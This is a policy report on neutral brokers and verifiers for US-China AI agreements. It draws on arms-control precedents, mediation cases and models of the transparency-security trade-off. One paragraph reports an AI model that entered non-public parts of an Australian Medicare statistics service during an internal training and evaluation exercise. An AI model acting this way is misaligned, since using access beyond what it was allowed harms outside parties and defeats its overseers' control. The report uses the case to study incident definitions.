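# Neutral brokers and verifiers for international AI agreements

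## What would a third party do in an AI agreement?

In diplomacy, a third party is a state, organisation, firm or technical system, other than the rivals, that helps them make or keep an agreement. A broker is a third party that helps rivals reach a deal by carrying messages, hosting talks, proposing terms or holding assets. Once a deal exists, a verifier has to gather and assess evidence of whether each side is keeping it. The verifier may be an outside body or the other side. Governments have used third parties in both roles in arms control, hostage crises and trade, with mixed results.

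Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer subject for such deals. The United States and China lead the field and compete hard, but some of its dangers threaten both. For example, if an AI system malfunctioned and broke into a foreign network, the victim might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI-related incidents. According to the American account, their leaders have also endorsed human control over major military decisions. The published terms don't include verification or a role for any third party.

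### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Official US-China talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not outlast the Biden administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

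The two governments held no further official AI dialogue for more than two years. In May 2026 President Trump visited Beijing, where he and Xi agreed to start one. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the decision significant in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The first session took place in September, within the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations were modest. Before the session, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quoted the consultant Paul Triolo, who thought the two sides would try to settle basic terms, such as what defines a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time).

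Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the incident channel, which each government announced in its own words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the two versions. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". According to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The mismatch is harmless in a press statement but could do a good deal of harm in a treaty. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a channel for incidents with those systems alone would cover much less than a channel for AI incidents.

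The visit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had not produced a formal AI agreement.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the US in the dialogue, raised expectations for its November session in a speech in New York on 10 November. He predicted an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what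 should happen after an alert. They also had not announced a date for the session.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the one new agreement reported from the meeting rests mainly on Bessent's account. He told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Elsewhere in the interview he spoke only of "major" military actions and operations, which is a much narrower promise. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The article doesn't mention a joint pledge about military decisions,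 the incident channel, a session of the dialogue or any means of checking. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work. An outsider could hardly check the pledge, since it concerns how orders pass through an army's chain of command. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

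### Seven jobs for an outsider

Edelman, interviewed for Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), described the AI dialogue as resting on mutual interest without mutual trust. Rivals in that position have sometimes found an outsider useful. The help comes in seven forms:

- Carry messages. Switzerland passed messages between Washington and Tehran for decades after the two broke off relations in 1980.
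- Host talks. Finland and Austria took turns hosting the American-Soviet negotiations that led to the missile agreements of 1972.
- Hold assets. Algeria's central bank held Iranian money in an escrow account in London in 1981 until the American hostages had left Iran.
- Collect data. The organisation in Vienna that prepares for the nuclear test ban treaty runs a worldwide network of seismic stations and other sensors, and shares the readings with its members.
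- Inspect. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear plants and check that no material has gone missing.
- Judge. A World Trade Organization panel rules on whether one member's tariff breaks its promises to another.
- Guarantee. Britain and Italy promised in 1925 to help France or Germany if either attacked the other across their border.

Third-party roles differ in how much the outsider has to know. Switzerland could deliver a sealed message without knowing what it says. An inspector needs access, and access that shows compliance also exposes secrets that a rival could use (the transparency-security trade-off). Inspecting and judging are separate tasks, even where one organisation does both. For example, an inspector reports that ten machines are missing, and a judge decides whether their absence breaks the agreement. A guarantor needs few secrets but a lot of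 power or money, because its promise is only as credible as its ability to punish a cheat or help the victim.

Rivals can do some verification themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile silos by satellite, and presumably neither would have seen a need for a neutral satellite. A third party has to offer something the two sides lack, such as access that one would refuse the other, or a verdict that neither could dismiss as self-serving.

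### Neutral and independent

A third party is neutral if it has no stake in which rival gains, and independent if neither rival controls it through money, appointments, law or supply. People often use the two words interchangeably.

India is a near example of a third party that is independent but not neutral. Neither the United States nor China appoints its officials or funds its government, but India has a disputed border with China, and so a strong interest in which of the two gains the advantage.

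A third party could also have impartial staff and still depend on one side. A testing laboratory in Geneva, for example, might employ scientists who don't care who wins but run its tests on American chips. AsiaOne reported that in mid-November the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. American rules therefore already reach facilities in other countries. If the laboratory tested Chinese models on such chips, it would need Washington's tolerance to stay open.

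Funding from several states, or chips from a second supplier, could make the Geneva laboratory more independent, but no amount of funding would remove India's interest in its own border.

### What an outsider could see or count

Whether an outsider can do any of these jobs for AI depends on what there is to inspect. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts over weeks or months until the model performs well. The computation that produces or improves a model is called a training run. It runs on AI chips, which are processors built to do many simple calculations at once. Developers house these chips by the thousand in data centres, warehouses with heavy power supply and cooling. Compute is the processing the chips do, counted in operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication.

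Of these, the data centre is the easiest to spot, because a satellite can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its electrical substation. Chips are small but countable, because few firms can make the best ones and sellers keep records, which an inspector inside the building could check against the racks. American sales records will cover a smaller share of the chips in China over time, though, because they don't include chips made in Chinese factories. The Nvidia H200 is the most advanced American chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and Bessent said that China was ordering few of them as it builds up its own chip industry.

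Nobody can see compute directly, but an outsider can estimate it:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × running time × share of top speed achieved

An H200 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, by the usual measure for training. Ten thousand of them at full speed would take about 116 days to do 10^26 operations, the compute threshold above which a 2023 Biden executive order required developers to report a training run. (Trump later revoked the order.) Real runs achieve well under full speed, and at 40% of it the same job would take about 290 days. An outsider who knew a site's chip count and electricity bill could therefore estimate the most training the site could have done in a year.

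Determining what those operations were for is harder. The chips that train a model can also run it for users, and the two uses may look much alike from outside the facility. Counting compute shows that a large training run was possible, but evidence that one took place has to come from inside, through the machines' logs, the staff, or attestation. Attestation is a signed, tamper-evident report by the hardware or software of what it has run.

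Model weights are the hardest case for a third party to verify, because an outsider can confirm that a particular file exists but cannot show that no copy exists anywhere else. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

### Four commitments and the jobs they need

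The least demanding promise is to warn the other side of incidents, and it is the only one of the four that Washington and Beijing have begun to make. Two governments can warn each other directly, but political disputes can close their channels. Beijing suspended several military channels with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A third party that could carry messages during a freeze would be an inexpensive backup. The rivals might also want it to help judge what counts as an incident. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the countries have no shared criteria for when to notify and no common understanding of how to respond, so a technical failure could still be mistaken for an attack.

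One recent case shows how awkward the definition could be. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. It found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the United States would have had to notify China of this under an agreement. The victim was Australian and the harm apparently slight, but the same event on a Chinese government server might have looked like espionage. The case also suggests that a third party could collect evidence from victims in other countries, who may know of incidents that the responsible government would rather not report.

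If governments agreed to declare any training run above a set compute threshold, someone would have to receive the declarations. Each government may hesitate to give its rival a schedule of its most important projects, so a third party could hold the declarations sealed and open them only in a dispute. It would also have to collect data on chips and power and carry out inspections to learn whether declared runs matched their descriptions and whether undeclared runs were going on elsewhere. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests beginning with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. That would be a sensible first step, but it would not test whether declarations were true.

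Testing models before release is the commitment closest to what Bessent forecast in November, although exchanging notes on how to test is a much weaker commitment than promising to do it. A real promise would require someone to run or observe the tests and someone to judge the results. An outsider could also hold the test questions, since a developer that knows them in advance can train its model to pass. Testing before release matters most for open models, because a developer can withdraw a faulty service but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Brookings analysts list the treatment of open models among the issues that the dialogue has yet to settle. Testing before release would have missed the Australian case, because that model misbehaved while still inside the company building it.

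The most demanding commitment would be a ban on training runs above a compute threshold. A government that kept to the ban while its rival secretly broke it could fall behind in a technology that both regard as decisive, so it would want strong evidence that no forbidden run was under way anywhere, including at undeclared sites. Getting that evidence would take more data collection and inspection than the other three commitments require. The agreement would also need a judge who could rule quickly, because a four-month run might finish before a slow judge ruled. Guarantees would matter too. Each side might deposit money or some of its chips with a third party, on terms that compensate the other side if the depositor cheats.

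Chip export controls complicate the bargain because Washington already limits Chinese compute without Beijing's consent, and Beijing would probably want to negotiate over those limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A cap is therefore the least likely of the four commitments for now, though it would give an outside verifier the most work.

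## When do rivals let outsiders inspect them?

Two rivals that agree to inspections nearly always send their own people to inspect each other, which arms control specialists call party-on-party inspection. The alternative is an inspectorate, a standing international body with its own inspectors. States have mostly turned to one when a treaty has many members.

### Who inspects whom

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden has built a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817, according to its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and graduate students spent two days working with the data. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by one of the teams (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), examined 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance, from 33 treaties between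 1959 and 2015. The parties inspected each other in 95% of cases in bilateral treaties, and an institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases in multilateral ones.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. The other 38 mechanisms were multilateral. The paper's percentages imply that members inspected each other in 20 of these, slightly more than half, while a body created by the treaty did the inspecting in 10 and an existing organisation did it in 8.

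These numbers are small. If the 38 multilateral mechanisms were independent, the true rate behind the 47.4% could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 63%. They aren't independent, because the 99 mechanisms come from only 33 treaties, an average of three each, and the same negotiators presumably chose the inspectors for each mechanism in a treaty. (Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements in the same data.) The gap between the bilateral and multilateral rates is too wide for these problems to explain, but its cause is less certain. Several of the best-known bilateral treaties are American-Soviet, so the 95% bilateral rate may partly reflect the habits of two governments.

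The sample also leaves out agreements without verification and treaties that failed because the parties couldn't agree on inspectors, which are the cases that would be most useful here. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that 40% of the weapons regulated by 128 agreements had no oversight at all.

Chennery and colleagues also found that institutions conduct nine of the 13 challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects another, but run only about a fifth of all the mechanisms. They conclude that institutional credibility matters most when relations are hostile. They may be right, but if two cases had gone the other way, institutions would conduct only seven of the 13. Challenge inspections are also concentrated in multilateral treaties, where institutions are common anyway.

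### The gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the main example of how far two rivals can go without outside help. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history, describes the treaty's most intrusive provision, which let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years.

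The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, where a factory had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still making the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-20's second stage was 20 centimetres shorter than the SS-25's.

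The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant. When a railcar big enough to hold a banned missile came out, they could use a machine that worked like an X-ray to measure the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and look inside with the cap off. This is a form of managed access, or inspection under agreed limits, with sensitive items covered or kept out of reach. The Americans learned whether the missile was an SS-20, but little about how the factory built the SS-25.

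In return, Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. According to the same history from the Federation of American Scientists, 400 to 500 vehicles passed in and out each week, and the inspectors checked large loads with a tape measure and a fixed rod. The American general in charge told reporters that escorts would make sure the visitors "do what they have to, but no more", according to another chapter from the Federation.

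The arrangement took time to get working. The scanner at Votkinsk was still not working at the end of the first year, and the United States considered its monitoring there incomplete without it. A commission of the two governments handled procedural disputes in Geneva. The arrangement nevertheless lasted, and the American mission later continued under START, a treaty on long-range missiles, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

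No outsider took part at any stage, and it's hard to see what one would have added. Each government trusted its own staff, had only one foreign plant to watch round the clock, and could answer the main question with a measurement. AI is harder to check this way. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and inspectors have no equivalent of those 20 centimetres to measure on the outside of a data centre.

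### Neighbours with an outside partner

Argentina and Brazil inspected each other and also let an outsider inspect them. Each worried about the other's nuclear programme, and both had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They began reciprocal inspections under a declaration of November 1990, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The following July they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, or ABACC, to check that neither was diverting nuclear material to weapons.

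ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes an organisation that Argentina and Brazil share equally. Each country nominates two of the four members of the governing commission and supplies six of the 12 members of the secretariat, and the top two officials swap posts every year. The inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries and take time away from their usual jobs for particular missions. Argentines inspect Brazilian sites and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones, so although ABACC has the form of an inspectorate, the two parties are inspecting each other. In 2025 ABACC had 98 inspectors, carried out 119 inspections and covered 75 facilities.

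Argentina and Brazil let an outsider, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspect their nuclear facilities alongside ABACC, their joint inspection agency. The two governments and the two agencies signed an agreement in December 1991, which took effect in 1994, and the agencies now inspect jointly. They also share surveillance, and in 2024 ABACC owned 47 of the 80 cameras in the two countries. This division of labour makes sense because a neighbour's inspectors know the industry and have a strong motive to look hard, while the IAEA can assure everybody else that the neighbours aren't covering for each other.

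ABACC found no evidence of a violation in 2024, but that record alone can't show how well the system would catch a determined cheat, because a clean result would also be likely if neither Argentina nor Brazil wanted to cheat. Conditions were also unusually favorable, since both countries had returned to civilian rule in the 1980s and neither had a nuclear arsenal to protect. Even so, Brazil screened its new uranium centrifuges from IAEA inspectors in 2004, citing commercial secrets.

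### Why access is hard to grant

Brazil's screens are a small example of what Coe and Vaynman (2019) call the transparency-security trade-off, in which a state that opens up to inspection also gives secrets away. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they use this trade-off to explain why states spend so much on arms when a deal to limit them would leave both sides better off. They argue that fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side in.

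In their model one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. In each period a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor catches it with probability τ. Either way the deal ends, and the cheater loses a reward for complying worth at most S. A successful cheater gains G from the new weapons, and the attempt costs k. Leaving out a discount for time, honesty pays if:

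[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the chance that the deal ends times the most the cheater could lose if it does. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus the cost of cheating. Better monitoring makes the left side larger. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum monitoring that satisfies the condition the "transparency requirement."

Sometimes a state can meet the requirement through spies and satellites. Between the world wars the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Where such methods fall short, the monitored state has to open up, which raises τ but may also help the other side in a war. The security requirement is therefore an upper limit on openness, beyond which the monitor would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating takes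 more openness than is safe, no deal is possible.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring exposed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could safely open up as far as necessary. The online appendix shows that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

The historical cases fit the model fairly well. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspections of his palaces and of the office that both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded his life. American officials took this as a sign that he still had weapons. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that France might stop believing in the British guarantee against German attack. In the first round of the INF negotiations, the United States proposed inspections at any time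 and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The second round succeeded with much narrower access.

The arms races in these settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose the settings themselves and show only that a severe trade-off sometimes arose in each. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty over a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can also open the way to agreements, some with light monitoring and some with intensive verification. Politics may determine whether rivals seek an agreement, within limits set by the trade-off.

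Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could remove the trade-off. It would have all the access it needed but reveal only whether the inspected state was complying. Each side would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep its findings from the other side's spies.

### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much an outsider could change. Two rivals are negotiating over access, a, which runs from 0 (no inspectors) to 1 (inspectors anywhere, at any time). The chance of detecting a violation is a. The loss from exposed secrets is a², so it grows slowly at first and faster as access increases. Each side wants a detection chance of at least 0.7 and will accept a loss of at most 0.25.

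Suppose first that the rivals inspect each other. Detection of 0.7 requires access of 0.7, which causes a loss of 0.7² = 0.49, nearly twice the limit of 0.25. Cutting access to 0.5 would bring the loss down to the limit, but half of all violations would then go undetected, so no level of access satisfies both conditions.

Now suppose they send an outsider, who sees everything a rival's inspectors would have seen but passes on only a share s of the secrets. The loss becomes s × a². At access of 0.7, the deal works if s × 0.49 ≤ 0.25, so s can be at most 0.51. Even an inspector who leaked half of the secrets would be good enough here. If the inspector leaked only a quarter, the two sides could allow full access.

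The outsider may also fail by underreporting violations. If it reports only nine out of ten that it finds, access has to rise to 0.78 to compensate, and the tolerable leak falls to 41%. With both leaking and underreporting, what governments believe about the inspector matters as much as what it does, so an inspector that never leaks is still no use to a government that suspects it of leaking.

### Three inspections or seven

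In 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States came closer to a deal to let outsiders inspect them than at any earlier point in the Cold War, though they disagreed partly over the outsiders themselves. Both countries wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the West wanted to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. In August 1960, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviets proposed three. The following year the Soviets withdrew their offer, complaining that the West wanted to send "NATO spies".

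Khrushchev renewed the offer of inspections in December 1962, partly because of a misunderstanding. He believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said the United States would accept two to four visits. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. The two conversations at issue took place without an interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

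By the spring of 1963 the Americans wanted seven visits a year and the Soviets offered three. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev in April that the gap "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), took up an idea from the neutral countries at the Geneva talks to set a quota over several years, so that either side could use its visits more flexibly. A contemporary press report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the new Western figure at 30 visits over seven years, or just over four a year. If that is right, the two sides were about one visit a year apart.

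Khrushchev then withdrew the offer. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks quotes the American envoy, Averell Harriman, reporting on 15 July that Khrushchev would allow no inspections. Three weeks later the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, for which the West had insisted on inspections.

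The trade-off explains part of this. Khrushchev often said that more than three visits would amount to spying, and Kennedy had offered to accept safeguards on the inspectors' travel to address that fear. But a government that could accept three visits should be able to accept a fourth, so the number was probably not the main obstacle. Khrushchev wrote in January 1963 that he considered inspection unnecessary and had conceded it only to get an agreement. Harriman guessed that by July Khrushchev mainly wanted to isolate China, which he did not expect to sign.

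Moscow would not have accepted an outsider to run the inspections. The Western draft put a worldwide detection system under a single administrator. Khrushchev objected that such controls would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party", and his negotiators asked for a three-man body instead. The neutral states at Geneva could contribute a compromise but not run the inspections.

### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

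Better seismometers might have saved the comprehensive ban by reducing the need for visits. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that AI may not follow that pattern. Daley begins with the test ban dispute and notes that neither number came from a technical expert, since both were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

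He then imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a compute threshold, while a jointly governed secretariat checks records of chip use. A state that worries about what its rival could infer from the records will hand over less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Smarter analysis can extract more evidence from the remaining data, but also more secrets. A series of harmless-looking totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or, when combined with data on power use and hiring, when its next model is due. Since a rival can store the data and analyse it years later with better tools, the inspected state has to assume the worst. Domestic opponents of the deal point to the remaining doubt and demand more access, which adds to the original worry.

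Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, make a good case that better sensing is one of the developments that make arms control easier. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, and they attribute the later success of similar talks to improved satellites. This is compatible with Daley's argument, because his loop occurs only when a state can respond to better analysis by withholding data, and a satellite photographs a missile silo whether or not its owner agrees. For AI, much of the evidence has to come from inside the data centre, so a government could withhold it.

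In the invented example, the loop could shrink the room for a deal. Suppose new software raises detection by a tenth at any given level of access but doubles the loss from exposed secrets. The rivals would then need access of only 0.64, but the loss would rise from 0.49 to 0.81. An outsider could pass on at most 31% of what it saw, down from 51%. If the software improved detection without making exposed secrets more damaging, that limit would instead rise to 62%. Whether the room for a deal shrinks or grows depends on which effect is larger, and Daley offers no measurements of either.

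Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected state should be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The obvious candidates are cryptography and information barriers (devices that measure something secret and show the inspector only a yes or no). Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. He also wants joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden. Scientists ran such tests for the later nuclear test ban treaty, but it took them two decades.

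### What an outsider adds for two parties and for many

Two rivals can verify an agreement without revealing too much to each other by using an outside inspector or, as the INF negotiators did, by narrowing inspectors' access. An outsider is worth the trouble when the necessary access would reveal too much to a rival and cannot be narrowed further, provided that both governments trust the outsider to reveal only cheating. An outsider can also convince other countries, as the IAEA does for Argentina and Brazil. The INF Treaty had no outsider to do this. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and neither country had agreed to accept an outsider's ruling.

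The case for an outside inspector is much stronger when an agreement has many parties, because the number of pairs of states grows much faster than the number of states. Two states form one pair, but 20 form 190, and the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention form 18,528. Most of those pairs would never bother to inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat solves this problem and produces findings that are harder to dismiss as political.

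Small members also gain evidence that they could not collect themselves. Great powers can check on others with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. All ten clauses in the Uppsala data that protect these means from interference come from bilateral treaties. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as permanently installed cameras, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors that treaty parties send to each other.

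Judging by this record, the United States and China would start by inspecting each other under a bilateral agreement. But other countries host some of the relevant chips and cloud services, and Daley thinks a real regime would need their cooperation. A Gulf state might not want American or Chinese inspectors in its data centres, and might more readily admit someone from neither country. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin by overseeing laboratories under bilateral agreements while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who have a worldwide treaty in mind, think bilateral exchanges will not be enough and want a new, purpose-built inspectorate.

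## Does a mediator have to be neutral?

Diplomats usually call a broker a mediator, and most people expect a mediator to be neutral. The political scientist Oran Young wrote in 1967 that a third party has a meaningful role only if the rivals think it has nothing to gain from helping either of them. Saadia Touval, who studied mediation in the Middle East, argued in 1975 that a mediator could succeed without being impartial. Kydd went further in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), arguing that in some negotiations only a biased mediator can help.

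### What a mediator changes

Suppose two governments are bargaining over how many inspections to allow each year. One asks for ten but would settle for four, while the other offers two but would accept six. Both would accept any number from four to six, but neither wants to concede first, because its rival would treat the concession as the new starting point. If each privately tells a mediator its true limit, the mediator can propose five.

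Terms are easier to accept when a mediator proposes them. A leader who has called a rival's terms outrageous can hardly sign them soon afterwards, but can agree to a mediator's proposal without seeming to give in. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* cites research showing that combatants are more willing to accept mediation when a settlement requires unpopular concessions, because the mediator gives them political cover.

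The deal might still fail because each side wants the other to act first. A mediator can get around this by holding money or goods until both have done their part.

The example assumes that both governments tell the mediator the truth. The first would do better to claim that it cannot go below six, and the second to claim that it cannot go above four. If both did so, the mediator would see no room for a deal.

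### Algeria and the American hostages

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and held its staff hostage. Ten days later President Carter froze the Iranian government's assets in American banks, including their overseas branches. A United Nations commission went to Tehran in February 1980 but left without seeing the hostages. The United States broke off relations in April, and Iran's leaders refused to negotiate with American officials face to face. In November Iran's parliament set four conditions for freeing the 52 remaining hostages: the United States had to promise not to interfere in Iran, release the assets, cancel American legal claims and return the late Shah's wealth.

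Iran and the United States both asked Algeria to act as intermediary, according to the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981). Algeria was friendlier to Iran's revolution than Washington was, because it had won its own independence in a revolutionary war, and it represented Iran's interests in Washington. Its foreign minister, Mohamed Seddik Benyahia, dealt with an American team under Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, according to the Algerian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Day Algiers Secured the Release of American Hostages Held in Iran*. For about ten weeks the Algerians carried proposals between the two sides, questioned each about its terms, and explained to the Iranians what American law allowed a president to do. Carter could not hand over the Shah's wealth, for example, but he could help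 Iran sue for it in American courts. In December Iran asked for $24 billion in deposits and guarantees, which Washington refused.

The agreement of 19 January 1981 was unusual in that Algeria issued the terms as its own declaration, and the United States and Iran separately declared that they would abide by them. Carter (1981), in *Statement of Adherence on the United States-Iran Agreement*, said that the undertakings would bind both countries once Iran had made an equivalent statement and Algeria had received both. Iran's leaders could therefore accept an American offer without signing anything alongside an American, and both sides were bound by the same words.

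Iran did not want to free the hostages before it had its money, and the United States did not want to pay before the hostages were out. Algeria's declaration solved this with escrow, in which a third party holds assets until the two sides have met agreed conditions. On 20 January the United States moved Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, according to an award of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal (1986). A separate opinion in the same case puts the transfer at over $7.955 billion in cash, gold and securities. Algeria would release the funds only after certifying that all 52 hostages had left Iran safely. Both governments could see that the United States no longer controlled the money and that Iran did not have it yet. The hostages flew out on an Algerian aircraft that day, minutes after Ronald Reagan had succeeded Carter.

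Iran received about $2.9 billion of the money at once. Another $3.7 billion repaid loans that groups of banks had made to Iran, and $1.4 billion stayed in escrow while Iran and the banks argued over other debts.

The accords also moved American companies' lawsuits against Iran to a new tribunal in The Hague. Each government names three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six choose the other three. If they can't agree, an outside official chooses. Part of the remaining Iranian assets went into a Security Account to make sure that winning claimants got paid. The two governments picked the Dutch central bank to manage the bank that would hold the account, according to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981). Iran promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but let it stay below that minimum from late 1992, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had to refill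 it. The tribunal has closed about 3,900 cases and awarded American claimants more than $2 billion.

Algeria had some luck with its timing. Iraq had invaded Iran in September 1980, so Tehran needed money, and both sides preferred to finish before Reagan took office. The accords are good evidence that a mediator can design a deal between governments that refuse to meet, but weaker evidence that it can persuade them to seek one.

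### Oman's back channel

Oman later helped the same two governments by bringing them together for face-to-face talks. It had good relations with both. American forces used its bases, and Iranian troops had helped its sultan defeat a rebellion in the 1970s. In 2010 and 2011 Omani envoys helped free three American hikers from an Iranian prison, which gave Washington some reason to think they could get results in Tehran.

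American officials flew secretly to Muscat, the Omani capital, in July 2012. A more senior team under William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, met Iranian diplomats there in March 2013. The Americans said they would explore whether Iran could keep a limited uranium enrichment programme, an offer that would have caused an uproar if made publicly. Progress was slow until Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president that June. The secret talks then produced much of the interim nuclear deal of November 2013, which led to the full agreement of 2015. The United States was one of six powers officially negotiating with Iran, and the other five learned of the secret talks late.

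Oman's main contributions were secrecy and a record of following through. It did not need to know much about centrifuges, because the experts were talking to each other. The election probably mattered more than the host, since the talks Oman hosted before it had produced little.

### Pakistan and Qatar in the 2026 war

The war that began with the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 disrupted these arrangements. Oman and Qatar had facilitated earlier talks, but Iran fired on Gulf states early in the war. *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the US-Iran deal* (Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pakistan, which borders Iran and gets on well with both governments, took over. In March Pakistan confirmed that it was relaying messages between them (Arab News, *Why is Pakistan involved in a US-Iran peace deal?*, 2026). Its staff used a secure system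 and faced a possible life sentence for leaks, while the army chief, Asim Munir, had a direct line to Trump. A truce followed in April. Trump later said that he had not really favoured it but "did it as a favor to Pakistan", which shows how a mediator can make a concession easier to explain.

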